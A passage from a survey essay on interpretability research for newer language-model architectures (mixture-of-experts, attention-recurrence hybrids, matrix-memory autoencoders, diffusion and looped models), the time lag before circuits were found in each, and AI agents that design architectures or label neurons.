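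Studies in 2021, 2022 and 2024 looked for experts that specialized in a subject such as medicine or French, but found no clear pattern. Such specialists would have made the router's choices easy for interpretability researchers to understand. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that each expert instead handles a collection of narrow, mostly unrelated topics. For each expert, they found the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then generated a description of each feature and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

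The researchers reasoned that if an expert had a single subject, all 20 of its features should fall into one group. Features picked at random would fall into about 16.6 groups. The experts' features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B. One group is a strict standard, since a medical expert's features for anatomy and for diseases could easily land in different groups, but a single subject would be unlikely to spread across eleven.

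Lasy and colleagues think that training causes some of this. Developers penalise a router that overuses a few experts. When a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router can spread the work evenly only by sending tokens on the same subject to different experts. Lasy and colleagues describe each expert from its features. A language model that used these descriptions to predict routing in gpt-oss-20b scored 0.49, against 0.30 with descriptions based on which tokens each expert receives. Much of the routing remains unexplained.

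*The Expert Strikes Back* (April 2026) found that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary MLPs, and that the gap grows as each token uses a smaller fraction of the experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (April 2026) found that routing is hard for people to interpret, with unrelated inputs activating nearly the same experts in deeper layers. It argues that because the router is linear, it sends tokens with similar activations to similar experts, so understanding the routing is at least as hard as understanding those activations. Both findings can be right, because a neuron can be easy to label even if nobody can say why the router chose its expert.

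Tools for models of this kind arrived in May 2026 with *Qwen-Scope*, an open suite of sparse autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including mixture-of-experts versions.

### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

Hybrid models mix attention layers with recurrent ones. Besides Jamba, released examples include Nvidia's Nemotron-H, IBM's Granite-4.0-H, Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which came out in February 2026. Qwen3.5 places one ordinary attention layer after every three layers of linear attention. Despite its name, linear attention is closer to a recurrent layer, because it compresses past tokens into a memory of fixed size, which saves a lot of space. For a text of 256,000 tokens, Jamba needs 4 gigabytes to store keys and values, while Mixtral, an attention-only model that uses about as many parameters per token, needs 32.

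Hybrids break the assumption that only attention moves information between tokens, so a search of the heads misses whatever the recurrent layers carry.

Lieber and colleagues published the first description of a hybrid's internals in the paper that introduced Jamba. On a film-review task, a small pure Mamba model scored 48.8 and a hybrid of the same size scored 90.9, partly because Mamba kept giving answers such as "Very Good" where the examples in the prompt said "Positive". The hybrid had 12 attention heads that focused on the example answers, much as induction heads do. Lieber and colleagues called this "anecdotal evidence", since they looked at attention maps without removing any heads.

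In April 2025, Bick, Xing and Gu described in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* how language models look things up in a prompt. A "gather" head condenses each piece of text, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, into that piece's last token. An "aggregate" head then combines the pieces and picks out the relevant one. They found this pair in both transformers and pure state-space models, but the state-space versions moved less sharply from one piece to the next. In hybrids such as Zamba-2-7B, attention layers took over the aggregating.

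In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention heads in two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini-1.6, then tested whether the models could retrieve a fact planted in a long text. With no attention, all three scored zero, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question. Keeping about 15 per cent of the heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval. The researchers concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on attention, with no contribution from the recurrent layers.

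The ablations were sound, but the conclusion drawn from them was too strong. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrids a list of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. When they removed only the earliest linear-attention layer and kept every attention layer, accuracy fell to 5 per cent or less. They traced the retrieval in Qwen3.5-9B to attention layer 19 and the block of three linear-attention layers just before it. Then they ran two prompts with the same list but different questions, and copied the block's output at the last token from the first run into the second. In 99 per cent of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. Copying only the block's recurrent state had the same effect.

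The recurrent layers therefore compute the query, and attention uses it to do the lookup. Removing attention stops the lookup, which is why Michalak and Abreu saw a score of zero, but that result doesn't show where the query came from.

Zeng and colleagues also showed that ablation alone can be badly misleading in a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, where five such blocks share the job. Removing all five left accuracy at 100 per cent, but copying them from another prompt redirected 98 per cent of answers. The backup heads in GPT-2 small had caused the same problem on a smaller scale.

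They then put Qwen3.5-9B's block into a Granite model with 7 billion parameters, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' activity. Granite scored 94 per cent with the foreign block, and zero with its own blocks removed and not replaced. The reverse swap worked much less well. Qwen, cut off after layer 19 for this test, scored 46 per cent, compared with 35 per cent with no block and 75 per cent with its own. These results come from an artificial lookup task, so it is still unclear how far they apply to retrieval from ordinary documents.

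Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, had studied a harder question two months earlier. If a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is has to find "Alice" before it can find "garden". They copied the last token's activity from one story to another in which three explanations predict three different answers:

- In the first story Alice is in the office, so "office" means that the copied activity already held the answer.
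- In the second story Alice is in the garden, so "garden" means that it held only the name "Alice".
- Bob's entry in the second story is in the position that Alice's had in the first, and Bob is in the kitchen, so "kitchen" means that it held a position in the list.

They repeated the copy at every layer of twelve models. In Nemotron-H, activity from just before the last attention layer mainly favoured "garden", and activity from after that layer mainly favoured "office". Recurrent layers had carried the name forward, and a few attention heads had used it to find the place. Attention accounted for 95 per cent of the conversion from name to answer, though only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens in Nemotron-H are attention layers.

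Retrieval sometimes continues after the last attention layer. In four of the seven hybrids tested, writing a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers that follow it multiplied the odds of the matching answer by 1.3 to 2.7. These layers found the fact by its key, so they were doing some lookup of their own.

Recurrent memory also holds information other than facts, such as which language to reply in. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, ran Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 on a text, then kept only attention's stored keys and values or only the recurrent state. The models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their exact-recall accuracy with only the keys and values, and none with only the recurrent state. They kept the language of the reply 70 to 80 per cent of the time with only the recurrent state, and 1 per cent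 with only the keys and values. When the researchers combined the keys and values from one text with the recurrent state from another, the answer took its content from the first text and its language from the second. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) found a similar split by ablation in Qwen3.5, with attention mattering more for retrieval and recurrence more for predicting ordinary text.

Kale and colleagues' September 2026 paper seems to be the earliest to identify components in both the recurrent and attention parts of a released hybrid model and test both sets by intervention. It came two and a half years after Jamba.

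### Sparse autoencoders for a matrix memory

None of these experiments shows what an individual entry in the recurrent memory stands for. Qwen3.5's linear attention uses a design called Gated DeltaNet, which stores its memory as a matrix, S. Each token writes to the matrix with a key k and a value v:

S_t = α_t ( I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

Here α is a forget gate, β sets the strength of the write, and I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. The bracket erases whatever the memory already holds under the same key, and the last term stores the new value there. Take an empty memory, gates of 1, a key of (1, 0) and a value of (2, 3). The write is

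k vᵀ = [ 2 3 ; 0 0 ]

with a semicolon between the rows. A later token with the query (1, 0) reads back (2, 3), and one with the query (0, 1) reads back nothing. If another token now writes the value (5, 1) under the same key, the first row becomes (5, 1) and the old value is gone.

An ordinary SAE doesn't work here because its features are lists of numbers in the residual stream, and the layer expects a matrix. A researcher can flatten the matrix into a list and train an SAE on that. In Qwen3.5-0.8B each head's memory is 128 by 128, so every feature would have 16,384 numbers, with no constraint on their values. Such a feature can rebuild the memory quite well even if no single token could write it. For example, the matrix [ 1 0 ; 0 1 ] is not one column multiplied by one row, so it takes at least two writes to produce.

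Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, a preprint from May 2026 with a single author, restricts the features to matrices that one token could write. Each is one column multiplied by one row, which mathematicians call a rank-1 matrix, and takes 256 numbers to describe. Young trained these SAEs on the memory of Qwen3.5-0.8B as it read 5,000 web passages, then tested whether a feature could stand in for the model's own write:

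1. Find a token where the SAE activates at least one feature, and take the strongest.
2. Remove what the model wrote to memory at that token.
3. Insert the feature's matrix, scaled by the feature's activation.
4. Let the model carry on, and measure how far its next-token probabilities move from those of the untouched run.
5. Do the same with the write deleted, and with a random rank-1 matrix in its place.

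The table gives the median shift in the probabilities, measured by KL divergence (0 means no change), for one head in each of three layers.

| Layer | Positions | Feature inserted | Write deleted | Random matrix | Feature beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The feature did better than deletion at 92.4 per cent of the 4,851 positions. Young repeated the test on Mamba-2-370M, a pure state-space model whose memory updates take a different form, using features shaped to match. These features did better than deletion at 88.1 per cent of 2,500 positions.

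Doing better than deletion is a weak test, though. Going by the medians, the feature undid about 63 per cent of the damage that deletion caused in layer 9, but less than 30 per cent in layers 1 and 17. A feature can also do better than deletion without representing anything recognisable, although Young describes a few that seem to, such as one that activates on proper nouns the text has just introduced.

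The paper also gives a formula for how a feature in memory changes the score of a later word. The formula multiplies how much of the write the gates have kept, how well the feature matches the later token's query, and how well the token's readout matches the word. Young reports that it explains 98 per cent of the variation in the measured effects, with no fitted parameters. The appendix, however, describes estimating the first factor by least squares, which makes a close fit less surprising. In a test on single edits, the formula predicted the direction of the effect correctly 84.6 per cent of the time, but the correlation between predicted and measured sizes was only 0.16.

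Steering the memory worked better. Young picked words the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th and wrote a direction matching each word into memory at three consecutive tokens, at three times the strength of the model's own writes. The chosen word then appeared in every continuation, up from a third.

The same recipe failed on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, where features beat deletion at only 48 per cent of 600 positions, no better than chance. The SAE for this model rebuilt the memory more accurately than the one for the small model, so low rebuilding error doesn't guarantee features that can replace a write. The formula failed on the 4B model and on Mamba-2, and steering had no effect on Mamba-2. Allowing each feature two column-and-row pairs instead of one brought almost no gain.

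Rank-1 training may not be necessary for Gated DeltaNet. Young also trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened matrix and kept only the best single column-and-row approximation of each feature. In layer 9, this beat deletion 91.4 per cent of the time, compared with 91.3 per cent for WriteSAE. The replacement must have the right shape, but a researcher can apparently impose that shape after training. On Mamba-2, training with the right shape helped by about six and a half points. When Young retrained the SAE from a different random start, fewer than 1 per cent of its features closely matched the originals, so labelled features from one run would be of little use for the next.

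For now, outsiders can use *Qwen-Scope* to read the residual stream of a hybrid such as Qwen3.5, but they have no dependable way to read its memory feature by feature, except perhaps in the smallest model.

### Altered residual streams

Hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance proposed in September 2024, replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones and mix them at every layer:

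H_{ℓ+1} = M_ℓ H_ℓ + b_ℓ f( a_ℓ · H_ℓ )

H is the stack of streams, f is the layer, a sets how much the layer reads from each stream, b sets how much it writes to each, and M mixes the streams. DeepSeek published a more stable version at the end of 2025, in which mixing preserves the total across the streams, and used it in its V4 models in 2026.

Suppose a model has two streams, and each layer's mixing matrix M keeps 90 per cent of each stream and adds 10 per cent of the other. If an early layer writes a 1 to stream one, ten layers later stream one holds 0.55 of it and stream two holds 0.45. Researchers can still split the final score into contributions from each layer, but they have to record every M and multiply each contribution by the matrices that come after it. If M depends on the input, they have to do this for each prompt. They also have to decide which stream, or which combination,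 to read with a sparse autoencoder or logit lens.

Moonshot AI proposed a larger change, attention residuals, in March 2026 and tested it in a model with 48 billion parameters. Each layer takes a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs and computes the weights with softmax, as attention does between tokens. Layer 10 might give layer 2's output a weight of 0.6, and layer 11 might give it 0.05, so there is no single stream that all later layers read. In the simplest version, a steering vector added to the input of layer 10 reaches layer 20 only through its effect on layer 10's output.

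No interpretability study of a language model with either change seems to have appeared.

### Diffusion and looped models

A diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, in no fixed order. LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, came out in February 2025, and Google demonstrated the experimental Gemini Diffusion that May. According to Dubach, LLaDA matches a Llama 3 model of the same size, and Gemini Diffusion produces 1,479 tokens a second.

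Diffusion language models predict many positions at once, and a word near the end can influence one near the start. Most circuit work on transformers instead looks at the last token, where the model predicts the next one, and relies on tokens not being influenced by later ones. The cause of a choice in a diffusion model may also lie in an earlier pass, so a researcher who patches 50 positions over 10 passes has 500 places to test in every layer instead of 50. The earliest interpretability study of these models may be *DLM-Scope*, from February 2026, which trained sparse autoencoders on released diffusion models and found readable features.

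Looped models run the same block of layers several times before answering, which gives them more computation without more weights. Examples include Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters from February 2025, and ByteDance's Ouro, from that October. Removing a layer from such a model removes it from every pass, and the same weights may do different work on different passes, so a researcher has to patch a layer in one pass at a time.

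In July 2025, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* applied the logit lens and a variant of it to Huginn to see whether the model works through arithmetic step by step as it loops, and found little sign that it does. The readability of the model's activity also changed abruptly from one layer of the loop to the next and depended on the lens. Nobody seems to have published a tested circuit for a released looped or diffusion language model.

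## The four lags compared

For the four main architectures, the time from first use to first tested circuit fell from 31 years to 22, then to four and a half, then to under three. In the table, the first number in brackets is years since first use and the second is years since adoption. A minus sign means the milestone came before adoption.

| Architecture | First use | Adoption | First description | First tested circuit | General tooling |
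|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | 2012 | Nov 2013 (24; 1) | March 2020 (31; 7.5) | Early 2018 (29; 5.3) |
| LSTMs | 1997 | 2013 in speech, Sept 2016 in translation | June 2015 (18; 2 or −1.3) | March 2019 (22; 6 or 2.5) | None yet (29+; 13+ or 10+) |
| Transformers | June 2017 | Oct 2018 | June 2017 (0; −1.3) | Dec 2021 (4.5; 3.2) | July 2024 (7; 5.8) |
| State-space models | Late 2021 | None in pure form | March 2024 (2.3) | July 2024 (2.7) | None yet (about 5) |

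Under stricter standards, the convolutional circuit would date from January 2021, the transformer circuit from March 2022, and the transformer's first description from the 2019 studies of BERT. None of these changes would affect the order of the circuit lags.

The state-space row mixes two designs, because its lag is counted from S4 but the circuit is in Mamba. Counted from Mamba's release at the start of December 2023, the lag is about seven and a half months. That figure can't fairly be compared with the 31 years, which cover a whole family of networks. Counted from the release of the particular model studied, the lag was about five and a half years for InceptionV1, nearly four years for GPT-2 small on the name task, and seven and a half months for Mamba-370M. The lags still shrink on this measure, though they partly reflect when somebody chose to study each model.

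### How much of the fall comes from the calendar

The four architectures appeared over 32 years, but researchers published all four circuits between March 2019 and July 2024. The older architectures would have longer lags even if all four circuits had appeared at the same time, so much of the fall in lag reflects when circuit research began.

One way to remove this effect is to measure each lag from the architecture's first use or from March 2019, when the first of the four circuits appeared, whichever is later. The lag is then one year for convolutional networks and two and three-quarter years for transformers. For state-space models, it is 2.7 years from S4 or seven and a half months from Mamba. Apart from the LSTM's lag, which is zero by definition, only the Mamba lag is still short.

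The trend is also flatter when the lags are counted from adoption. The lag to a circuit was 7.5 years for convolutional networks and 3.2 years for transformers. For the LSTM, it was 6 years counting from the speech record or 2.5 years counting from Google Translate, so whether the lag shrinks with each architecture depends on which date is used. Even a steady decline would be weak evidence of a trend, because three unrelated numbers would fall in that order by chance one time in six.

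The lag from adoption to general tooling has not shortened. It was 5.3 years for one architecture and 5.8 for another, and the other two don't have general tooling yet. The two figures are close partly by luck, because the tools are of different kinds. Lucid draws pictures of what neurons respond to, while Gemma Scope supplies trained dictionaries.

### Whether the methods were missing

*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) credits Olah and colleagues with introducing circuit analysis in 2020, and Elhage and colleagues with extending it to transformers in 2021. On this account, nobody could have found a circuit in an LSTM in 1999, because the idea did not exist yet.

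Missing methods can't be the whole explanation, however. Barez and colleagues trace the study of hidden units back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a trained network's neurons could encode interpretable features. In 1991, six years before the LSTM, Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to follow a simple recurrent network's state as it read a sentence word by word. Nothing obvious would have stopped someone from doing the same with an LSTM in 1998, and ablation would have been no harder.

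The more likely reason is that few people had cause to look. LSTMs were a specialist tool until 2013, and the first description of what their cells did came two years later. Barez and colleagues say that modern efforts to understand networks began "almost as soon as deep learning achieved practical success", which fits the gap of about a year between AlexNet and the first pictures of its deeper layers. The long lags from first use therefore mostly measure how long an architecture took to become popular. The time between adopting an architecture and finding a circuit in it is better evidence of how hard the work was, though for convolutional networks it also includes some time before anyone had the idea of looking for circuits.

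### How many people were looking

Published figures on the growth of interpretability research start too late to cover the early LSTM years. The closest thing to a headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post listing organisations that do technical AI safety work. It labels ten of them "interpretability", with about 122 full-time staff in total and founding dates of 2021 or later. Its headcounts are estimates from team pages and publications, and its founding dates can mislead. For example, it lists David Bau's group as founded in 2022, but Bau was already labelling neurons in 2017. It also puts Google DeepMind, which has a large interpretability team, in a different category.

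Paper counts show steeper growth:

- Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, counted interpretability and analysis papers at the two leading language-processing conferences, ACL and EMNLP. The number rose from 90 in 2020, the year the subject got its own track, to 160 in 2023.
- Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database. "Interpretable machine learning" returned 4 works for 2014 and 960 for 2024. "Mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning" returned only isolated works from 2010 to 2022, and 23 for 2024. They warn that much of this research appears on blogs and forums, which such databases don't index, so 23 is too low.
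- Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, report 143 submissions to the workshop in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026.

The last series overstates the growth in research. The share of submissions with a single author rose from 9 to 24 per cent, and Arditi and colleagues, who chaired the workshop, found that the single-author papers read as more AI-generated than average. Without them, submissions still rose from about 130 to about 600.

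A growing workforce could shorten lags even without better methods, because more people would be free to study each new architecture. These counts can't separate that effect from the effect of better methods, and they give little information about any one architecture. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the vast majority of mechanistic work had covered just convolutional image models, BERT-type text models and GPT-type text models, a list that leaves out LSTMs and state-space models. In September 2026 Nagaraj and colleagues still described the field as focused mainly on transformers, although MambaLens was available.

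Two people, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, worked out the Mamba circuit, and they ran every experiment on an RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card. Their speed is better explained by the existing work they could reuse than by team size or hardware.

### Inventing a tool and adapting one

Inventing an interpretability method requires working out what to measure and how to tell whether the answer is right, while adapting one requires finding where to apply it in a new architecture. Tools that researchers developed for transformers and later used on Mamba allow a rough comparison of the effort involved in each.

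| Tool | On a transformer | Wait since June 2017 | On Mamba | Wait since December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a stored fact (ROME) | 2022 | Almost 5 years | Spring 2024 | 4 months |
| Tuned lens | 2023 | Almost 6 years | April 2024 | 4 months |
| Circuit for the name task | November 2022 | 5.4 years | July 2024 | 7.5 months |
| Sparse autoencoders | September 2023 | 6.3 years | October 2024 | 10 months |

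Measuring the Mamba lags from S4 would make each about two years longer, but all four would still be shorter than the transformer lags. In the third row, the task is also the same for both architectures, since both circuits explain how a model picks the right name.

The steps that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso took show what adaptation cost them. MambaLens gave them access to the values inside a Mamba layer, and they searched layers instead of heads. They also used edge attribution patching, an automatic search that estimates how much each connection between two layers matters:

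score(i → j) ≈ (altered output of layer i − normal output of layer i) · gradient at the input of layer j

The search works on any model whose layers add to a residual stream, as Mamba's do. The original version takes a dot product at each token and adds the results over all tokens to give one score per connection. The Mamba version leaves out that sum, so each connection has a separate score at each token. Adapting the search took only this small change to the arithmetic and was easier than inventing it.

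Other tools took more work to adapt. ALTI, a 2022 method for measuring how much each token contributes to a transformer's answer, starts from attention scores, which Mamba doesn't compute. *LaTIM* (2025), which appeared 14 months after Mamba, rewrote Mamba's computation token by token so that ALTI could be applied. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* adapted attention knockout, which blocks the flow of information between chosen tokens, 17 months after Mamba appeared.

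The transformer's lag can be split in the same way. Its first circuit came four and a half years after its launch, and two and three-quarters of those years had passed before *Zoom In* set out the idea of a circuit in March 2020. The other 21 months were spent extending the idea from image networks to language models, which meant working out the mathematics of attention heads almost from scratch. This took far more work than adapting the tools to Mamba, even though Olah worked on both the image circuits and the transformer ones. Tools are easier to adapt when the new architecture resembles the old one in the parts they analyze, and Mamba, with its residual stream, resembles a transformer much more than a transformer resembles InceptionV1.

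### Where cheap adaptation breaks down

Hybrid models are the clearest evidence that interpretability can be slow to catch up. Tools for attention layers and for Mamba layers existed by the summer of 2024, but the first study to test both kinds of component together in a released hybrid came two and a half years after Jamba's release. That is longer than it took to extend circuit analysis from image networks to transformers. Some of the difference between the hybrid and Mamba lags arises because the hybrid studies met a higher standard than the Mamba study, using released models with billions of parameters.

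An adapted tool can also run without trouble and still mislead. Mamba-2, which came out in May 2024, groups the channels of a Mamba layer into heads that share one step size Δ, the number that sets how fast the state forgets. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, looked for the parts of each model that handle the start of a text, where Δ jumps. They picked out the units with the largest jumps and removed them:

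- In the original Mamba, this worked as expected. Removing those channels raised the prediction error far more than removing a random set of the same size.
- In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, the method picked out 254 heads, and removing them also did a lot of damage. But a second set, chosen by overall activation and sharing only 13 of those heads, did at least as much.
- Changing the Δ values that had identified the heads moved the error by at most 0.16 nats. Suppressing the same heads' output moved it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats.

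The heads clearly matter, since removing them cut the model's success at finding a fact planted in a text from 30 out of 30 to none. But the method had found only one of several sets of heads that would have passed the same test, and their effect came mostly from something other than the signal used to find them. Four transformers in the study showed no comparable overlap. Anyone who ran the test once on Mamba-2 would quickly have had a tested circuit, with no sign that there were others.

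The short Mamba lag has the same weakness, because it rests on a partial circuit for one task in a small model. Finding a partial circuit quickly is good evidence that interpretability tools run on a new architecture, but weak evidence that researchers will understand it sooner.

### The architectures that are missing

The table covers only architectures that people noticed. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso call Mamba "one of many new RNN-like architectures", and few of the others have attracted much interpretability work. Researchers have little reason to explain an architecture that fails to catch on, so interpretability never catches up with it.

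This selection makes the recent lags in particular look short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mamba were one of five recurrent designs published in late 2023, and that the other four still had no tested circuit in late 2026. The typical wait among the five would be almost three years and still growing, instead of seven and a half months. The selection also leaves out old designs that failed, but the lags for the oldest surviving designs are already so long that adding unfinished ones would change the comparison less.

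The record covers only four lags and leaves out failures, so it can't show that lags are shrinking in general. It supports fairly well the narrower claim, based mainly on Mamba, that researchers can often reuse an existing tool within months if the new architecture keeps the parts the tool depends on. The work can still take years when an architecture combines familiar parts in a new way, as hybrids do.

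## AI systems that design architectures and AI systems that interpret them

People designed convolutional networks, LSTMs, transformers and state-space models, about one a decade. Since 2025, AI agents (language models that plan a task and run code to carry it out) have proposed hundreds of new layer designs. Other agents have taken over parts of interpretability research, such as labelling neurons and testing what an attention head does.

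### The 105 designs of ASI-Arch

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-Arch, a group of language models that searches for better linear attention layers. The search started from DeltaNet, the human design behind the Gated DeltaNet layers in Qwen3.5, and repeated one loop:

1. A language model takes one of the ten best designs so far, the records of earlier experiments and a few notes from a library of about 100 research papers, and writes code for a new design.
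2. Automatic checks reject near-copies of earlier designs and code that lets a token see later ones.
3. The system trains a model of 20 million parameters with the new layer and tests it. A debugging agent repairs code that crashes.
4. Another model compares the result with similar designs and records the lessons for the next round.

Each design gets a score:

fitness = ⅓ [ S(gain in prediction error) + S(gain on benchmarks) + judge ]

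S is a curve that flattens large gains, so no single test can dominate the score. The judge term, which makes up a third of the score, is a language model's rating of qualities such as elegance and novelty.

The main result is 105 designs from 1,773 experiments. An earlier version of the paper, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, reported 106. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which describes a broader system that also works on training data and training algorithms, repeats 105. The figure is easy to misread because most of the 1,773 designs never reached the test that the 105 passed.

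| Stage | Model size | Designs tested | Ahead of DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| Verification | 340 million | about 150 | 105 |
| Final test | 1.3 billion | 5 | 5 overall, 4 on unseen benchmarks |

Three-quarters of the designs beat DeltaNet at the smallest size, so this was evidently not hard. The figure of 105 depends partly on how many candidates Xu and colleagues chose to scale up.

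The best design's average accuracy was 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet's, while Mamba-2's was 0.34 points higher. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search and 0.29 on six new ones. The drop suggests that the search partly selected designs that suited its own tests, though Xu and colleagues take these results as evidence against overfitting. Alibaba chose Gated DeltaNet for Qwen3.5 even though it scored 0.58 points below plain DeltaNet in the same comparison, so differences of under a point are a poor guide to what developers will adopt. The five finalists trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42 to 99 per cent more memory.

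A language model classified the source of each design idea, attributing 52 per cent to published papers, 38 per cent to the system's own experiments and 10 per cent to original invention. Among the 105, the original share was under 7 per cent. The strongest designs mostly combine known parts, sending information through a short-range path, a long-range path and DeltaNet's memory, with gates that weight the paths for each token. A single layer would therefore present interpretability researchers with the difficulty they face in hybrids, because they would have to patch each path separately.

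*ИИ самостоятельно разработал 105 архитектур нейросетей* ("AI independently developed 105 neural network architectures"), an October 2026 article on the technology site iXBT, cautions that the result covers one kind of architecture and a chosen set of tests.

### Searches since then

Liu, An and colleagues (October 2026) used far fewer experiments and a much stronger model in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. Their team consisted of 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with written guidance from a different discipline, such as Bayesian filtering or streaming algorithms. In each of 80 rounds, one agent proposed a design, two others reviewed it, another wrote the code, and the system trained a model with 150 million parameters.

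With so few rounds, choosing who goes next matters. Liu and colleagues used a standard rule for balancing proven ideas against untried ones:

selection score = average reward + c √( log N / n )

Here N is the number of rounds so far, n is how many of them went to this agent, and c sets how strongly the rule favors agents that have had few rounds. If N is 40 and c is 0.2, an agent with an average reward of 0.2 after 10 rounds scores 0.32, and one with an average of 0.1 after 2 rounds scores 0.37, so the second goes next. The actual rule also discounts older rounds. Without the disciplinary guidance, the search stalled early.

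The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a recurrent vector to the matrix memory of Gated DeltaNet-2, a human-designed architecture from 2026. At 1.3 billion parameters, it beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every test category. The agents could change how a layer stores and reads its memory, but had to keep the model's depth, the width of its residual stream and its feed-forward network. Tools that read the residual stream should therefore still run on the new design, but anyone studying its memory would have to patch both the vector and the matrix.

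In November, the company doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) described an agent that identifies what a network is failing to learn and changes the data, objective, update rule or architecture while training continues. These are the company's claims about its own system.

The largest models tested in the two linear-attention searches both have 1.3 billion parameters, but Liu and colleagues trained theirs on about seven times as much text.

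### From a good score to a deployed model

No developer seems to have confirmed that a deployed language model uses an architecture that one of these agents proposed. That is weak evidence that none does, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their architectures. Some products do use smaller components found by older automated searches. In 2017 a search by Google researchers picked out Swish, a form of the SiLU function that Mamba uses, and many language models now use it. Google's MobileNetV3, an image network for phones, came partly from a search over arrangements of standard blocks. In both cases people chose the options that the search could consider.

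A promising design has to pass three more stages before anyone outside a laboratory uses it. Developers first check whether its advantage survives at larger sizes. In an invented example, a new design has 3 per cent less error than the old one at 20 million parameters, but its error falls by 8 per cent with each tenfold increase in size, while the old one's falls by 10 per cent. The new design is still slightly ahead at 200 million parameters but behind at 2 billion. Tests that stop at 1.3 billion could miss a similar reversal at a larger size.

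Someone then has to write code that runs the design quickly on real hardware, which can take longer than coming up with the idea. DeltaNet's update rule dates from 2021, but as first written it processes tokens one after another, and graphics processors are fast only when they handle many at once. In 2024, Songlin Yang and colleagues rearranged the calculation, which made the design practical at scale. The agents' searches account for this stage only roughly. ASI-Arch stopped any design that trained more than twice as slowly as the baseline, and Liu and colleagues set the limit at 1.2 times.

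The last stage is a full training run. DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours and 14.8 trillion tokens. The whole ASI-Arch project used about 20,000 GPU-hours, on different hardware, and trained its finalists on 15 billion tokens. Agents have greatly reduced the effort of proposing designs but not the compute needed for a full training run, and a company is unlikely to commit that much compute on the basis of a half-point gain in a small model.

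A recent human design took only nine months to go from a paper to a released model. Yang and two colleagues posted Gated DeltaNet in December 2024, and Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which uses it, in September 2025.

### Labelling neurons by machine

Automated interpretability has its own starting point in May 2023, when Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL:

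1. Show GPT-4 passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short explanation.
2. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and some other passages, and ask it to predict the activations.
3. Score the explanation by the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match.

In an invented example, the explanation "words about football" fits neuron A but is too broad for neuron B, which responds only to "scored".

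| Token | Predicted | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| striker | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| scored | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| twice | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| yesterday | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The project's 1.7 per cent is the share of neurons whose explanations scored above 0.7, where predictions account for about half of the variation in activations. Explanations that people wrote also scored poorly. A low score could mean that a neuron has no simple meaning, that its meaning doesn't fit in a short phrase, or that GPT-4 is bad at predicting activations. The correlation alone doesn't show which. Cammarata, whose agents re-examined the same model in 2026, now attributes the low scores mostly to the explanations.

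The scoring method was still an important advance. It turns an explanation into a prediction and needs only the network's activations, so it would work on a Mamba channel or a latent in a sparse autoencoder.

### Agents that run their own experiments

The 2023 method gave the explaining model a fixed set of passages. If they all mentioned French cities, the model could not check whether a Canadian city would have the same effect. Agents can write a passage that mentions a Canadian city and test it.

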